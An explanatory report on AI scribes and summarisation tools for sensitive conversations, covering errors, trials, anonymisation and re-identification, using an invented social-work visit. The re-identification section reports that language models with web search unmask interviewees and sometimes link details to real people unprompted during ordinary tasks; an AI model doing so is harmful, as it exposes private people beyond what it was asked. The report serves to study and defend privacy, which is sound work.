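# Summarising sensitive conversations with large language models: anonymisation, errors, bias, validation and monitoring

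## What happens between a recorded conversation and its summary?

A summarisation tool is software that turns a recorded conversation into a written summary, note or letter. It relies on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, an ability it can use to condense and rephrase. People in health care call these tools AI scribes, and British regulators call them "ambient voice technology". Social workers use much the same software for home visits and case meetings, banks use it for customer calls, and Britain's Home Office has piloted summaries of asylum interviews. Most of the research comes from clinics, so conclusions about other settings often have to be drawn from medical evidence.

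These conversations are sensitive partly because people talk about illness, violence at home or debt. In a consultation or a social work visit, one speaker also has power over the other, who may need treatment, money or permission to stay in the country, and who seldom gets to write the record. That record is kept, and other doctors and officials later use it to prescribe treatment and make decisions. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said that adults come back and ask to see the files that social workers kept on them as children.

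### One visit, step by step

In this invented example, Ruth, a social worker, visits Mina and her six-year-old son Sam because Sam keeps falling asleep in class. Mina's former partner, Daniel, has been violent and has agreed to stay away. Early on, Mina says Daniel hasn't been to the flat since March. Ten minutes later, explaining why Sam is so tired, she says, "He was here Sunday, shouting, and Sam didn't sleep." Ruth asks Sam whether he feels safe at home, and Sam says "mm-hm". Mina mentions that her sister Leila is on antidepressants and can't babysit any more. Ruth promises to ring the school on Thursday. Ruth also sees that the front door lock is broken but doesn't mention it.

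Ruth first has to tell Mina about the recording. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to tell people at the start of a session, and not to use the tool if the person objects. Staff do not have to ask for explicit consent when the tool only supports that person's own care. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, cites consent rates of 81.6% after a brief explanation and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. Mina's choice is harder than most patients' because she may suspect that refusing will look like hiding something.

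Ruth's phone then records only the sound of the visit, so the broken lock is already missing from the recording. Doctors have the same problem. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) followed 100 clinicians at an Australian hospital service who tried an AI scribe for 16 weeks. Some had to add findings they had read in the patient's history but never said aloud. Others had given the patient only the gist of a scan, when the family doctor would need the precise terms.

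Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript, which keeps Mina's words but loses the pause before she mentioned Sunday and the change in her voice. O'Kane and colleagues note that speech recognition often drops or mishears short replies such as "mm-hm", so Sam's answer may also be missing or wrong.

The next step is speaker attribution, which means deciding who said what. The tool in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, which Singapore General Hospital built for itself, labels the speaker and language of each word. An attribution mistake can change the meaning of a record without changing any of its words. If the software attributes Sam's "mm-hm" to his mother, the record shows the child saying nothing about his safety. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* therefore tells buyers to ask whether users can see the transcript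 and move a line to the right speaker.

Some organisations remove names, addresses and record numbers from the transcript before it goes to the language model. "Mina" becomes "Person 1", and a separate key allows the software to put her name back afterwards. The standard workflow that O'Kane and colleagues describe does not include this step.

The model receives the transcript, a prompt (written instructions) and often a template with headings. Ruth's template might have headings for the child's health, risks and agreed actions, but if it has none for the child's own views, the summary may omit Sam's answer. Some tools also give the model earlier records, so a sentence in the summary can come from an old file rather than the visit. Users can often type extra instructions, and NHS England warns that this can take a tool beyond its approved purpose, for instance if it comments on how well the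 professional performed.

A draft comes back quickly. With the Microsoft product in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, it usually took less than a minute. Ruth's might read:

> Mina reports that Daniel has not visited since March. Sam is sleeping badly and is tired at school. Sam said that he feels safe at home. Mina attends a domestic abuse support group. Ruth will contact the school on Thursday.

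Nobody mentioned a support group, so that sentence is a hallucination, a statement that the conversation does not support. The draft also leaves out Daniel's visit on Sunday. Leaving out something important that somebody said is called an omission.

Both definitions compare the summary with the conversation rather than with the truth. If Mina was lying about March, the first sentence is still faithful. The broken lock doesn't count as an omission either, though it may matter more than anything else Ruth learned that day. The sentence about Sam is only partly faithful. He made a sound of agreement, but "said that he feels safe" is much firmer than "mm-hm" from a six-year-old with his mother in the room.

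Ruth now has to review the draft. NHS England makes the user responsible for checking and correcting every output before it enters the record. The user should also consider whether details about other people belong in the record, so if the draft had mentioned Leila's antidepressants, Ruth would probably remove that detail. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan said, staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it, and line managers also check that the records do not read as though AI wrote them.

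Professionals can change a great deal at this stage. Memon and colleagues give an example in which the AI draft advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line but added that the patient should continue a daily dose of amoxicillin until surgery, and explained why. Across 21 pairs of drafts and final notes, they report that clinicians kept 58% of the AI text verbatim, but this figure is a word-overlap score, which also counts words that survive inside rewritten sentences.

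Filing the summary has its own risks. Some tools write it directly into the case system, while others require the user to copy and paste it, as staff do in Dumfries and Galloway. NHS England prefers direct filing, partly because pasting makes it easier to put a note in the wrong person's record. It also suggests ending the note with a line saying that the author had help from an AI scribe.

Finally, once a professional has signed off the summary, NHS England's guidance allows the organisation to delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Practice varies. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Hawaii in which the supplier kept both for 30 days.

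Deleting the recordings protects privacy, because a leak of recorded home visits would be dangerous. But suppose Ruth was tired and didn't notice that the summary left out Mina's remark about Sunday. Once the audio and transcript are gone, no record of that remark remains, and nobody can recover how Ruth worded her question to Sam or whether he hesitated. While the recording exists, Mina has a right to a copy, and a request from her should pause the deletion. NHS England regards her right to correct errors as met if staff fix the summary and then delete the rest, but that only works for errors somebody noticed. If Mina disputes the signed note a year later, there will be no recording to check it or her memory against.

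### Why a summary is more than a short transcript

Two careful typists working from the same clear recording should produce nearly the same transcript, but there is no single correct summary of a conversation. According to O'Kane and colleagues, transcription requires fidelity to what people said, whereas writing the record requires judgment about what is relevant and what a reader can safely do without. They also cite a finding that when different AI scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent across them. Some of the differences will be errors, but two summaries can also differ because each keeps true things that the other drops.

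The choices affect emphasis as well as content. One doctor in the Australian trial said that after a consultation about several problems, the tool stressed the more minor ones. Other clinicians found that summaries omitted the dates of events or left it unclear who was responsible for part of the care plan.

Mina's two statements about Daniel show the harder problem. The transcript contains both, but a summary can keep the first, keep the second, or report that she said one thing and later another. For a social worker, the contradiction may be the most important finding of the visit, since it could mean that Mina is afraid to say that Daniel has come back. Keeping only the latest statement often works, because people correct themselves as they talk, and it would give a better result than Ruth's draft did, but it would still hide the contradiction. If the summary includes only one of the statements,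 Ruth can't judge for herself what the contradiction means, and she may not notice that anything is missing.

### How widely organisations use the tools

Use of AI scribes is growing quickly, although the counts measure different things. Around 40% of Australian general practitioners were using them in a November 2025 poll, according to *AI tools for doctors* (Howden, 2026). In a study of five US academic institutions that had already decided to offer a scribe, 1,809 of 8,581 clinicians (21%) adopted one between June 2023 and August 2025, as Becker's reported in *How much are AI scribes actually cutting down EHR time?* (EHR stands for electronic health record).

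Use also varies among clinicians who have access to a tool. Half of the clinicians in the Australian hospital trial used it for two consultations a week or fewer. By contrast, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the University of Wisconsin's health system had 556 practitioners on its scribe by January 2026 and was using it for 64.2% of eligible notes.

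Figures for social work are much patchier. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found rapid adoption in a study covering 17 councils, but the study rests on 39 interviews and gives no national total. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users. The amount of paperwork in social work helps explain the tools' appeal. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and only 11 face to face with children and families.

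### What the randomised trials found

The largest claims about saved time come from weaker kinds of study. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated appointments, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* surveyed 263 clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe, and burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that fall came from the tool rather than from novelty or a quieter month.

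Randomised trials deal with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool. Paul Lukac of the University of California, Los Angeles, led the first large one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival product called Nabla, or work as usual. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and its main outcome was the time physicians spent writing notes.

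Compared with usual care, that time fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). In the DAX group it fell by 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of their visits, so these numbers reflect the effect of offering a scribe. The effect in visits where the scribe is used could well be larger.

The results on wellbeing were more alike. Work exhaustion scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the interval for Nabla just included zero. These were secondary outcomes from surveys, and the physicians knew which group they were in. Physicians in both groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

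The Wisconsin trial was smaller, with 66 practitioners, and used a stepped-wedge design. Everyone eventually got the scribe, a product called Abridge, but practitioners were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison. The two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Fulfilment rose, but Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the change was not statistically significant. After Afshar and Baumann removed extreme values from the logs, the reduction in time in notes was about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, and the reduction in work outside working hours was no longer significant. Reassuringly, the supplier did not fund the trial, but the participants had all said they were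 willing to use the tool.

The five-institution American study was not randomised, but it was far larger and its result was in the same direction. It found 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record per eight hours of scheduled patient time. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* restates this figure and a gain of about one extra visit every two weeks. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest savings are unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout. Perhaps the relief comes more from not having to listen, remember and type at once than from the time saved.

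Social work has nothing comparable. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week in his council's pilot, while Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the same webinar that social workers' estimates ranged from half their writing time to two or three minutes here and there. The Hawaii pilot is a reason to treat such estimates with care, because most clinicians there reported saving hours each week, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 minutes a day less on notes. Morgan's council plans to repeat its study of how staff spend their time after a year of full use of the tool.

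## Can a transcript be made anonymous?

Replacing "Mina" with "Person 1" and keeping a key is only pseudonymisation, because whoever holds the key can still tell whose home Ruth visited. A transcript is anonymous only if nobody can work out who the person is by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The difference matters in law, and in practice whenever a transcript is used outside the case it came from, for example when a supplier wants to test its tool on real conversations or a university wants to study them.

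Removing names is not enough to make a transcript anonymous. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or record number, identifies a person by itself, while an indirect identifier, such as a job, town or rare event, does so only in combination with other details. Software finds direct identifiers fairly well in tidy text but less well in recorded speech. Most tools don't look for indirect identifiers systematically.

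### Five methods, one transcript

Suppose Mina says this at the start of Ruth's visit (the surname, the address and the job are new to the invented example):

> 1. I'm Mina Petrov, P-E-T-R-O-V, and we're at 14 Alder Road in Thornby.
> 2. Daniel was here Sunday, shouting, and Sam didn't sleep.
> 3. I was the only night vet in town until the fire at the surgery.

The oldest automated method is **named-entity redaction**. Software marks the words that look like names, places, dates or numbers, and covers them with labels. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines rules for patterns such as phone numbers with a model trained to recognise names. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*, describe this approach as the foundation on which many more complex systems build. It might give:

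> 1. I'm NAME, P-E-T-R-O-V, and we're at ADDRESS in TOWN.
> 2. NAME was here DAY, shouting, and NAME didn't sleep.
> 3. I was the only night vet in town until the fire at the surgery.

The spelled-out surname remains because a string of single letters doesn't look like a name. The second line no longer shows who shouted and who lay awake, though numbered labels would make that clear. The third line hasn't changed because it contains no names.

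**Consistent realistic substitutes** replace each identifier with an invented one of the same type, and use the same replacement every time the original comes up:

> 1. I'm Clara Novak, N-O-V-A-K, and we're at 52 Mill Lane in Ashcombe.
> 2. Peter was here Friday, shouting, and Tom didn't sleep.
> 3. I was the only night vet in town until the fire at the surgery.

This reads naturally, and if the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. But the text now contains false statements that look true. If a court has barred Daniel from visiting at weekends, changing the day of his visit from Sunday to Friday hides that he broke the order. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) instructed its language model to replace every number, which in a medical consultation would include the doses.

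In **one-pass rewriting**, someone gives a language model a general instruction to make the transcript anonymous. The model might change Sam to "my son", Sunday to "the weekend" and the address to "a small town". It could easily leave the fire in, because the instruction doesn't mark a fire as identifying.

**Iterative rewriting** adds an opponent. A model reads the draft and tries to infer personal attributes, such as the speaker's age, sex, location and occupation. The rewriter then blurs whatever gave the answers away, and the two steps repeat until the guesses fail or the software reaches a set number of rounds. For Mina the result might be:

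> 1. I live in a town with my family.
> 2. Someone came to the house recently, shouting, and my child didn't sleep.
> 3. I worked nights until something happened at my workplace.

A stranger would struggle to find Mina from this, but it would also be hard for Ruth to use because the second line no longer mentions Daniel, the reason for her concern.

**Differentially private rewriting** replaces words at random, under a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the input. Suppose the word in the third line could have been "vet" or "nurse", and the method prints "baker". The limit requires that

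Pr(baker, if she said vet) ≤ e^ε × Pr(baker, if she said nurse)

and that the same holds for every other pair of words and every possible output. Here e is about 2.718, and the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how tight the limit is. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, so the printed word carries no information about what Mina said. At ε = 1 one can be at most 2.7 times the other. At ε = 10 it can be about 22,000 times the other, which is already a weak promise for a single word, and the epsilons of separate words add up over a transcript.

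DP-MLM uses a language model to propose replacement words and picks among them at random. With a low epsilon, Mina's third line might become "They sing a cold engine unless paper by the law", and the other two lines would be no more readable. With a high epsilon, it might become "I was the only night nurse in town until the fire at the hospital", which is readable mostly because it stays close to the original.

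Some researchers try to change a person's story while keeping what matters to a clinician. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) turns a psychiatric case history into a diagram of symptoms, treatments and events, with links showing what caused what and when. The software changes the ages, settings and life events, keeps the order and causal links, and writes a new history from the altered diagram. For example, Mina's fire might become a flood at a bakery that still cost her a job before Sam's sleep got worse. On 90 published teaching cases, this method preserved the diagnoses and made the histories harder to recognise than free rewriting by a carefully instructed language model did. Lim and Kim warn that free rewriting can also turn delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur, or add symptoms the patient never had, such as hallucinations. Their cases came from a textbook, so the method still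 needs testing on real conversations, which are messier.

### How many identifiers software finds

Recall is the share of the items a method should find that it does find. The largest recent British test is an Oxford study, *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine systems on 3,650 records from a group of NHS hospitals. Clinicians marked 17,496 of the nearly 480,000 words as identifying.

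Microsoft's Azure de-identification service reached a recall of 95.0%. GPT-4, given ten worked examples, reached 92.4%, and AnonCAT, a specialised tool, reached 85.0% after the researchers tuned it to the hospitals' records. Clinicians reached 98.6% when measured against each other's markings, and every disagreement came from someone overlooking a word. The test used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, so current models may well do better.

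A model can easily achieve high recall, the share of identifiers it finds, if it also removes a lot of harmless text. Llama-3-8B, a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers, found 99.0% of the identifiers when it had five examples to follow. But its precision, the share of removed words that were identifiers, was 7.7%, so it removed about 12 harmless words for every identifying one. Another small model, Gemma-7B, invented medical history, including an injury one month earlier.

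Anonymisation tools can also miss identifiers written in a local format. AnonCAT found only 24% of phone numbers before tuning and 99% afterwards. It had missed hospital extensions and bleep numbers because they didn't look like the phone numbers in its training data.

These results may not carry over to conversations. The Oxford records were written radiology and pathology reports, and only 31 of the 6,901 words marked as names belonged to patients or their relatives. The rest belonged to health professionals, whereas most of the names in a home visit belong to the family. The 95% recall on those records mostly measures how well the software finds doctors' names, hospital departments and dates.

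The figures vary more for dialogue. Albanese and colleagues, who work at or with the company Veritran, tested their substitution method on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations containing invented personal details. Their language models found 99% of the details, compared with 65% for Google's commercial service and 56% for Presidio. The choice of identifiers may partly explain the gap, because the test included usernames, account numbers and order numbers, and a general-purpose tool may have no rule for those.

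They also checked whether the conversations were still useful by asking a language model questions about 50 of them. When an answer depended on a name or similar detail, accuracy was 96% with the better of their two models, after the software restored the original details. Accuracy was 26% with a method that only deleted words, even though that method's recall was 98%.

Redaction can miss identifiers and also remove harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that a data provider's system based on Presidio missed 159 names in tutoring transcripts. It also found that 93% of the items the system removed as phone numbers, and 99% of those removed as driving licence numbers, weren't identifiers. Most numbers in a maths lesson are part of the maths. Consultations also contain many harmless numbers, and losing a blood pressure reading or a dose could ruin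 the summary.

### What 95% means for a whole transcript

Recall describes single identifiers, whereas privacy depends on the whole transcript, because one missed surname can be enough. If a transcript contains 20 identifiers and the software finds each one independently with probability r, the chance that it finds them all is r multiplied by itself 20 times:

- 95% recall: 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36
- 98.6% recall, the Oxford clinicians' figure: 0.986^20 ≈ 0.75
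- 99% recall: 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

A family giving its history can mention 20 identifiers in a few minutes. A tool with 95% recall would leave at least one identifier in almost two out of three transcripts with that many. Removing every identifier from 95% of them would take a recall of about 99.7%. The Oxford records were easier in this respect because they averaged fewer than five identifying words each.

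In practice, misses aren't independent, because software that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time somebody says it. For a given average recall, more transcripts therefore come out completely clean than if misses were independent, while the others leak the same name repeatedly. The people whose names leak are likely to be those with names that are rare in the software's training data.

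### What speech recognition adds

Speech recognition software must transcribe a recording before these tools can read it. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this step weakens detection. They wrote artificial conversations in 11 languages, including therapy sessions, emergency calls and police reports, had software read them aloud, and transcribed the audio. Their detector's average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 89.3 on the written conversations to 85.5 on the transcribed ones. When the detector had to mark exactly the right words, the score fell from 86.8 to 81.8.

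In one of their examples, a tourist reports a stolen passport, and the transcript gives the number as "one nine fr one two three four five six seven", which a rule that searches for a string of digits would miss. The transcript also writes a Paris postcode as "75,002", which looks more like a quantity, and puts part of a police officer's speech in the tourist's turn. A spelled-out surname can also be missed, because "P-E-T-R-O-V" may be transcribed as six separate words or as ordinary words that sound like the letters. A person reading the transcript aloud would still hear the name.

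The computer-generated voices in this test had no background noise, such as a television. On transcripts of ten real telephone calls between friends and relatives, the detector trained on transcribed speech scored only 72.6. Its score rose to 83.5 when details counted as found even if they were mislabelled. This is the fairer measure for anonymisation, because a postcode is hidden even if the software labels it as something else. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) reports a lower figure, a recall of 59%, for one of the detectors tested for a system designed to work live. The system's speech recognition got 24% of the words wrong on a difficult set of recordings.

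The overall word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, can hide mistakes in names. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that every dictation system in its comparison wrote names correctly less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, for a product from the company Deepgram. But names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words, so even that gap added just 0.2 points to the overall error rate. Much of the difference came from whispered speech and recordings with a fan running, and no system had a clear gap in quiet rooms. Buyers who care about anonymisation should therefore ask how accurately a system transcribes names in rooms like their own, because they can't learn this from a supplier's overall accuracy figure.

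Transcription errors occasionally protect people, because a sufficiently garbled phone number no longer identifies its owner, but this protection is unreliable. A detector may miss "Meena Petroff" because the spelling is unusual, while anyone who knows Mina will still recognise her name.

### Why removing every name can still fail

Even if the software removes every name, address and date from Mina's three lines, the third line still describes the only night vet in a town where a veterinary surgery burned down. Thousands of people are vets or live in towns like hers, but only one person fits the whole description, and the local paper probably covered the fire.

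Researchers have known for decades that facts which are harmless separately can identify a person when combined. A much-cited American estimate is that postcode, sex and date of birth together are unique for 87% of the population. Identifying someone this way from free text used to take patient work by a human investigator. Language models that can search the web have made it easier, and they may do it without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that such models sometimes linked details to a real person while doing an ordinary task that didn't require identifying anyone. They also repeated an earlier study that had matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to named individuals. In the test with the least information per person, the models identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

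The best evidence on interviews comes from 1,250 transcripts that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, after removing some details. In these interviews, an AI interviewer asked people about their use of AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications, some of them theses with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

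Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been told to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answer is reasonable if the participants understood how much a description of their research would reveal. Li doubts that they did, partly because the interviewer had assured some participants that nothing they said would be attributed to them personally.

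Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. They named 11 and judged nine of those names correct, but couldn't be certain because nobody has published a list of who the scientists were. They also ran a test with known answers, using 338 people on the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the software identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it offered were right. These users weren't trying to hide, though, and the researchers say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They think the models use the same clues that a skilled investigator would, only at a lower price.

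Deußer and colleagues, however, cite a study in which language models posed little risk to well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, although its researchers expected the risk to grow. Courts have lawyers and clerks to do the anonymising, but few social work departments could afford to do the same for routine visits.

### Rewriting put to the test: the AURA experiment

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested whether a better rewriting method could stop these searches without destroying the text. They tested their own method, AURA, alongside the others on the Anthropic interviews.

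The researchers first ran a search-based attack on all 1,250 transcripts and kept the 53 where they could verify that it had found the interviewee, or a small group such as a paper's co-authors. They then applied each anonymisation method to those 53. Finally, three language models with web search (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash) tried to identify the people from the altered text. An attempt counted as a success if any name the model offered was right.

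In AURA's first, "adaptive" stage, a model with web search lists the details in the transcript that could help identify this particular speaker. It adds them to a standard list of eight attributes: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. For Mina, it might add "worked nights as the only one in town" and "workplace fire". An iterative rewriter of the kind described earlier then blurs the text until a model can no longer infer the listed attributes.

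AURA uses that blurred version only to find the risky passages, which it takes to be those that differ from the original. A model writes several replacements for them and leaves the rest of the transcript alone. Further checks score each replacement on what it still reveals and what content it has lost, and AURA prioritises privacy when choosing between them.

To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 340 facts about the interviewees' backgrounds and 732 about what they did and thought, and combined these into 4,758 pairs. A pair might link an interviewee's profession to a worry about AI. The researchers then asked another language model how many pairs a reader could still recover.

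| Method | People identified, out of 53 (lowest and highest of three models) | Usefulness retained |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio redaction | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One-pass rewriting, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One-pass rewriting, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier iterative anonymiser | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight fixed attributes | 3 to 14 | 72.7% to 74.7% |
| AURA, adaptive | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
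| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

Presidio left between half and three-quarters of these people identifiable. One-pass rewriting protected privacy less well with detailed instructions than with brief ones, perhaps because the detailed instructions also told the model what to preserve. Differentially private rewriting at ε = 10 protected everyone, but nothing could be recovered from the text it produced. At higher values of ε, it kept less of the content than AURA did and, in most of the tests, left more people identifiable than AURA's adaptive version. Its mathematical guarantee helps little at these settings, since even ε = 10 for each word adds up to a huge total over an interview.

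Most of AURA's privacy advantage seems to come from the tailored list. When AURA and the earlier anonymiser used the same eight attributes and the same language model, attackers identified nearly the same number of people, an average of 10.7 with AURA and 11 with the earlier anonymiser. In that comparison, AURA retained 6.4 percentage points more of the content (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 12.7), so that benefit is likely but could be tiny. The sample is also small. Even zero identifications in 53 transcripts is compatible with a true identification rate of about 5%.

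These figures cover only 53 interviews, which the researchers chose because software had already identified the speakers, so they don't measure the chance that a redacted transcript will reveal someone's identity. The 53 make up 4.2% of the 1,250 interviews. If none of the others were identifiable, Presidio's 26 to 40 failures would amount to 2% to 3% of all the interviews.

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which searched all 1,250 published interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Wen and Li had no list of the real names, so they may have missed some. At that rate, an organisation that released 10,000 transcripts would expose about 340 people.

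Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their lives publicly online, so they would know the right answers. The strongest models identified the person in just under half of them. The researchers then masked the named entities in a sample of the interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. As with the 53, these percentages describe transcripts that were already easy to identify.

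The interviewees were professionals talking about their work, and many had left a public trail of publications, portfolios or company pages. A mother talking about her son's sleep usually has no such trail, so a stranger trying to identify Mina with a search engine might well find nothing. Her main worry may instead be people who know her. Daniel already knows that he came on Sunday and shouted, so he would recognise the second line even with every name removed. A neighbour might too, or a colleague of Ruth's who went to school with Mina. For records of family violence, recognition by somebody who knows the person may be the more serious risk, and none of the experiments above measures it.

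A transcript also can't be recalled once it is public. Li and colleagues point out that protecting a transcript against three models doesn't show that it is protected against later ones. They recommend testing a release against several attackers and telling participants about the remaining risk. The organisation can still withdraw a transcript if it is only available to a few approved researchers on a secure system.

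On the usefulness scores, AURA with the eight fixed attributes kept 95% to 97% of the facts about what people did and thought, but only 72% to 75% of those about who they were. That may be a good trade-off for a study of attitudes to AI, but a child-protection summary written from Mina's transcript couldn't leave out a quarter of the facts about the family.

### The voice as an identifier

Even if a transcript is perfectly anonymous, the original recording can still identify the speaker. Anyone who knows Mina would recognise her voice, and software can match a voice to other recordings of the same speaker. Organisations that only need the words can avoid this risk by not sharing the audio. Others need the audio, for example to study how depression or a stroke changes speech, or to let an outside auditor check whether a transcript is right.

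Voice anonymisation changes how a speaker sounds. Simple methods shift the pitch or alter the resonances of the voice. Voice conversion makes the recording sound like another speaker but keeps the timing, while resynthesis replaces the recording with a computer voice reading the transcript. Researchers measure protection with the equal error rate, which is the error rate of a voice-matching program set to accept strangers as often as it rejects the true speaker. At 0% the program always recognises the speaker, and at 50% it does no better than chance.

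Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, tested five such methods on 14 tasks in which software looks for signs of illness in speech. The tasks covered conditions such as depression, Alzheimer's disease and laryngitis, in five languages. Voice conversion brought the matching program close to guessing, with error rates of 43% to 51%. But voice conversion and resynthesis badly damaged the evidence of voice disorders, and after resynthesis the software detected them barely better than chance. This is unsurprising, because resynthesis replaces the speaker's voice with a computer voice reading the transcript. Mental health and memory tasks generally suffered less, since more of their evidence is in the words and pauses.

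According to earlier research cited in *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026), stuttering can disappear in the same way when a computer voice reads the text, though signs of many other speech disorders survive other kinds of anonymisation.

The best single method met the requirements for privacy and diagnostic accuracy on eight of the 14 tasks. A system that Cui and colleagues built to choose and adjust the method for each task met them on all 14. However, their privacy requirement was fairly lenient, because an equal error rate of 20% was enough to pass, and at that rate a matching program is still right four times out of five.

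Clinicians who listened to the altered recordings rated them suitable for sharing with outside researchers under a data agreement. The team shared one collection, made for research on suicide risk, with another institution. For that collection, the clinicians rated the preservation of meaning 4.78 out of 5 and the preservation of sound 3.56. They scored the removal of spoken personal details lower in crisis-line calls than in short speech exercises. The researchers suggest that every detail is harder to find in long, open-ended calls, and a home visit would present the same difficulty.

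Changing the voices in a recording can also affect what a summarisation tool can write. In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied voice conversion to 390 conversations, mostly simulated consultations, and then transcribed them again. Fresh transcripts of the original audio preserved 97.0% of nearly 26,000 clinical facts, compared with 77.9% after voice conversion. A doctor listening to the converted audio might miss fewer facts, since speech recognition may cope badly with artificial voices, and a language model did the scoring. But a summarisation tool works from the transcript, so its summary will lack any facts that speech recognition loses. An organisation that wants both good summaries and altered voices should transcribe the original recording first.

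Their system also replaced spoken names with invented ones, but recall was again a problem. In one recording it changed a patient's name from Doris to Nina, and the new audio contained "your name. Nina. So Doris". Across 601 planned replacements, the original detail remained audible in 21 cases with one speech generator and 28 with another. The check, which was done by a model, was inconclusive in a further 92 and 40 cases respectively.

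## How is a conversation protected when its summary must name the person?

A care record is only useful if readers know whose it is. If the note from Ruth's visit doesn't name Mina and Sam, the next social worker can't find it, and a doctor reading it can't tell which child isn't sleeping. Anonymisation is therefore better suited to research and analytics, where readers don't need to know who anyone was, than to record keeping. An organisation that has to keep the names can still limit which other people and companies see them.

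### Replacing names with codes and restoring them

One way is to hide the names only while the language model is working. Ruth's council could set up its software to:

1. find the names in the transcript and replace each with a code, so that Mina becomes PERSON_1, Sam PERSON_2 and Daniel PERSON_3;
2. store the key, which links each code to a name, on the council's own system;
3. send the coded transcript to a supplier's language model, which might write "PERSON_1 said that PERSON_3 came on Sunday and PERSON_2 did not sleep";
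4. look up each code in the key and put the names back before Ruth reads the draft.

The company that runs the model never receives the names, and Ruth gets an ordinary summary. But the audio has to be transcribed before the software can replace the names with codes. If the council sends the recording to an outside company for speech recognition, that company receives every name.

The method can fail when two people share a name or one person goes by two. Suppose Sam's teacher is also called Daniel, and Mina says he has offered to keep an eye on Sam. Software that gives every "Daniel" the same code merges the two men, and the summary could report that Mina's violent former partner will be watching over her son at school. If Mina instead calls her former partner "Daniel" when she claims he hasn't visited since March and "Dan" when she describes Sunday, the software may give him two codes,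 which would hide the contradiction.

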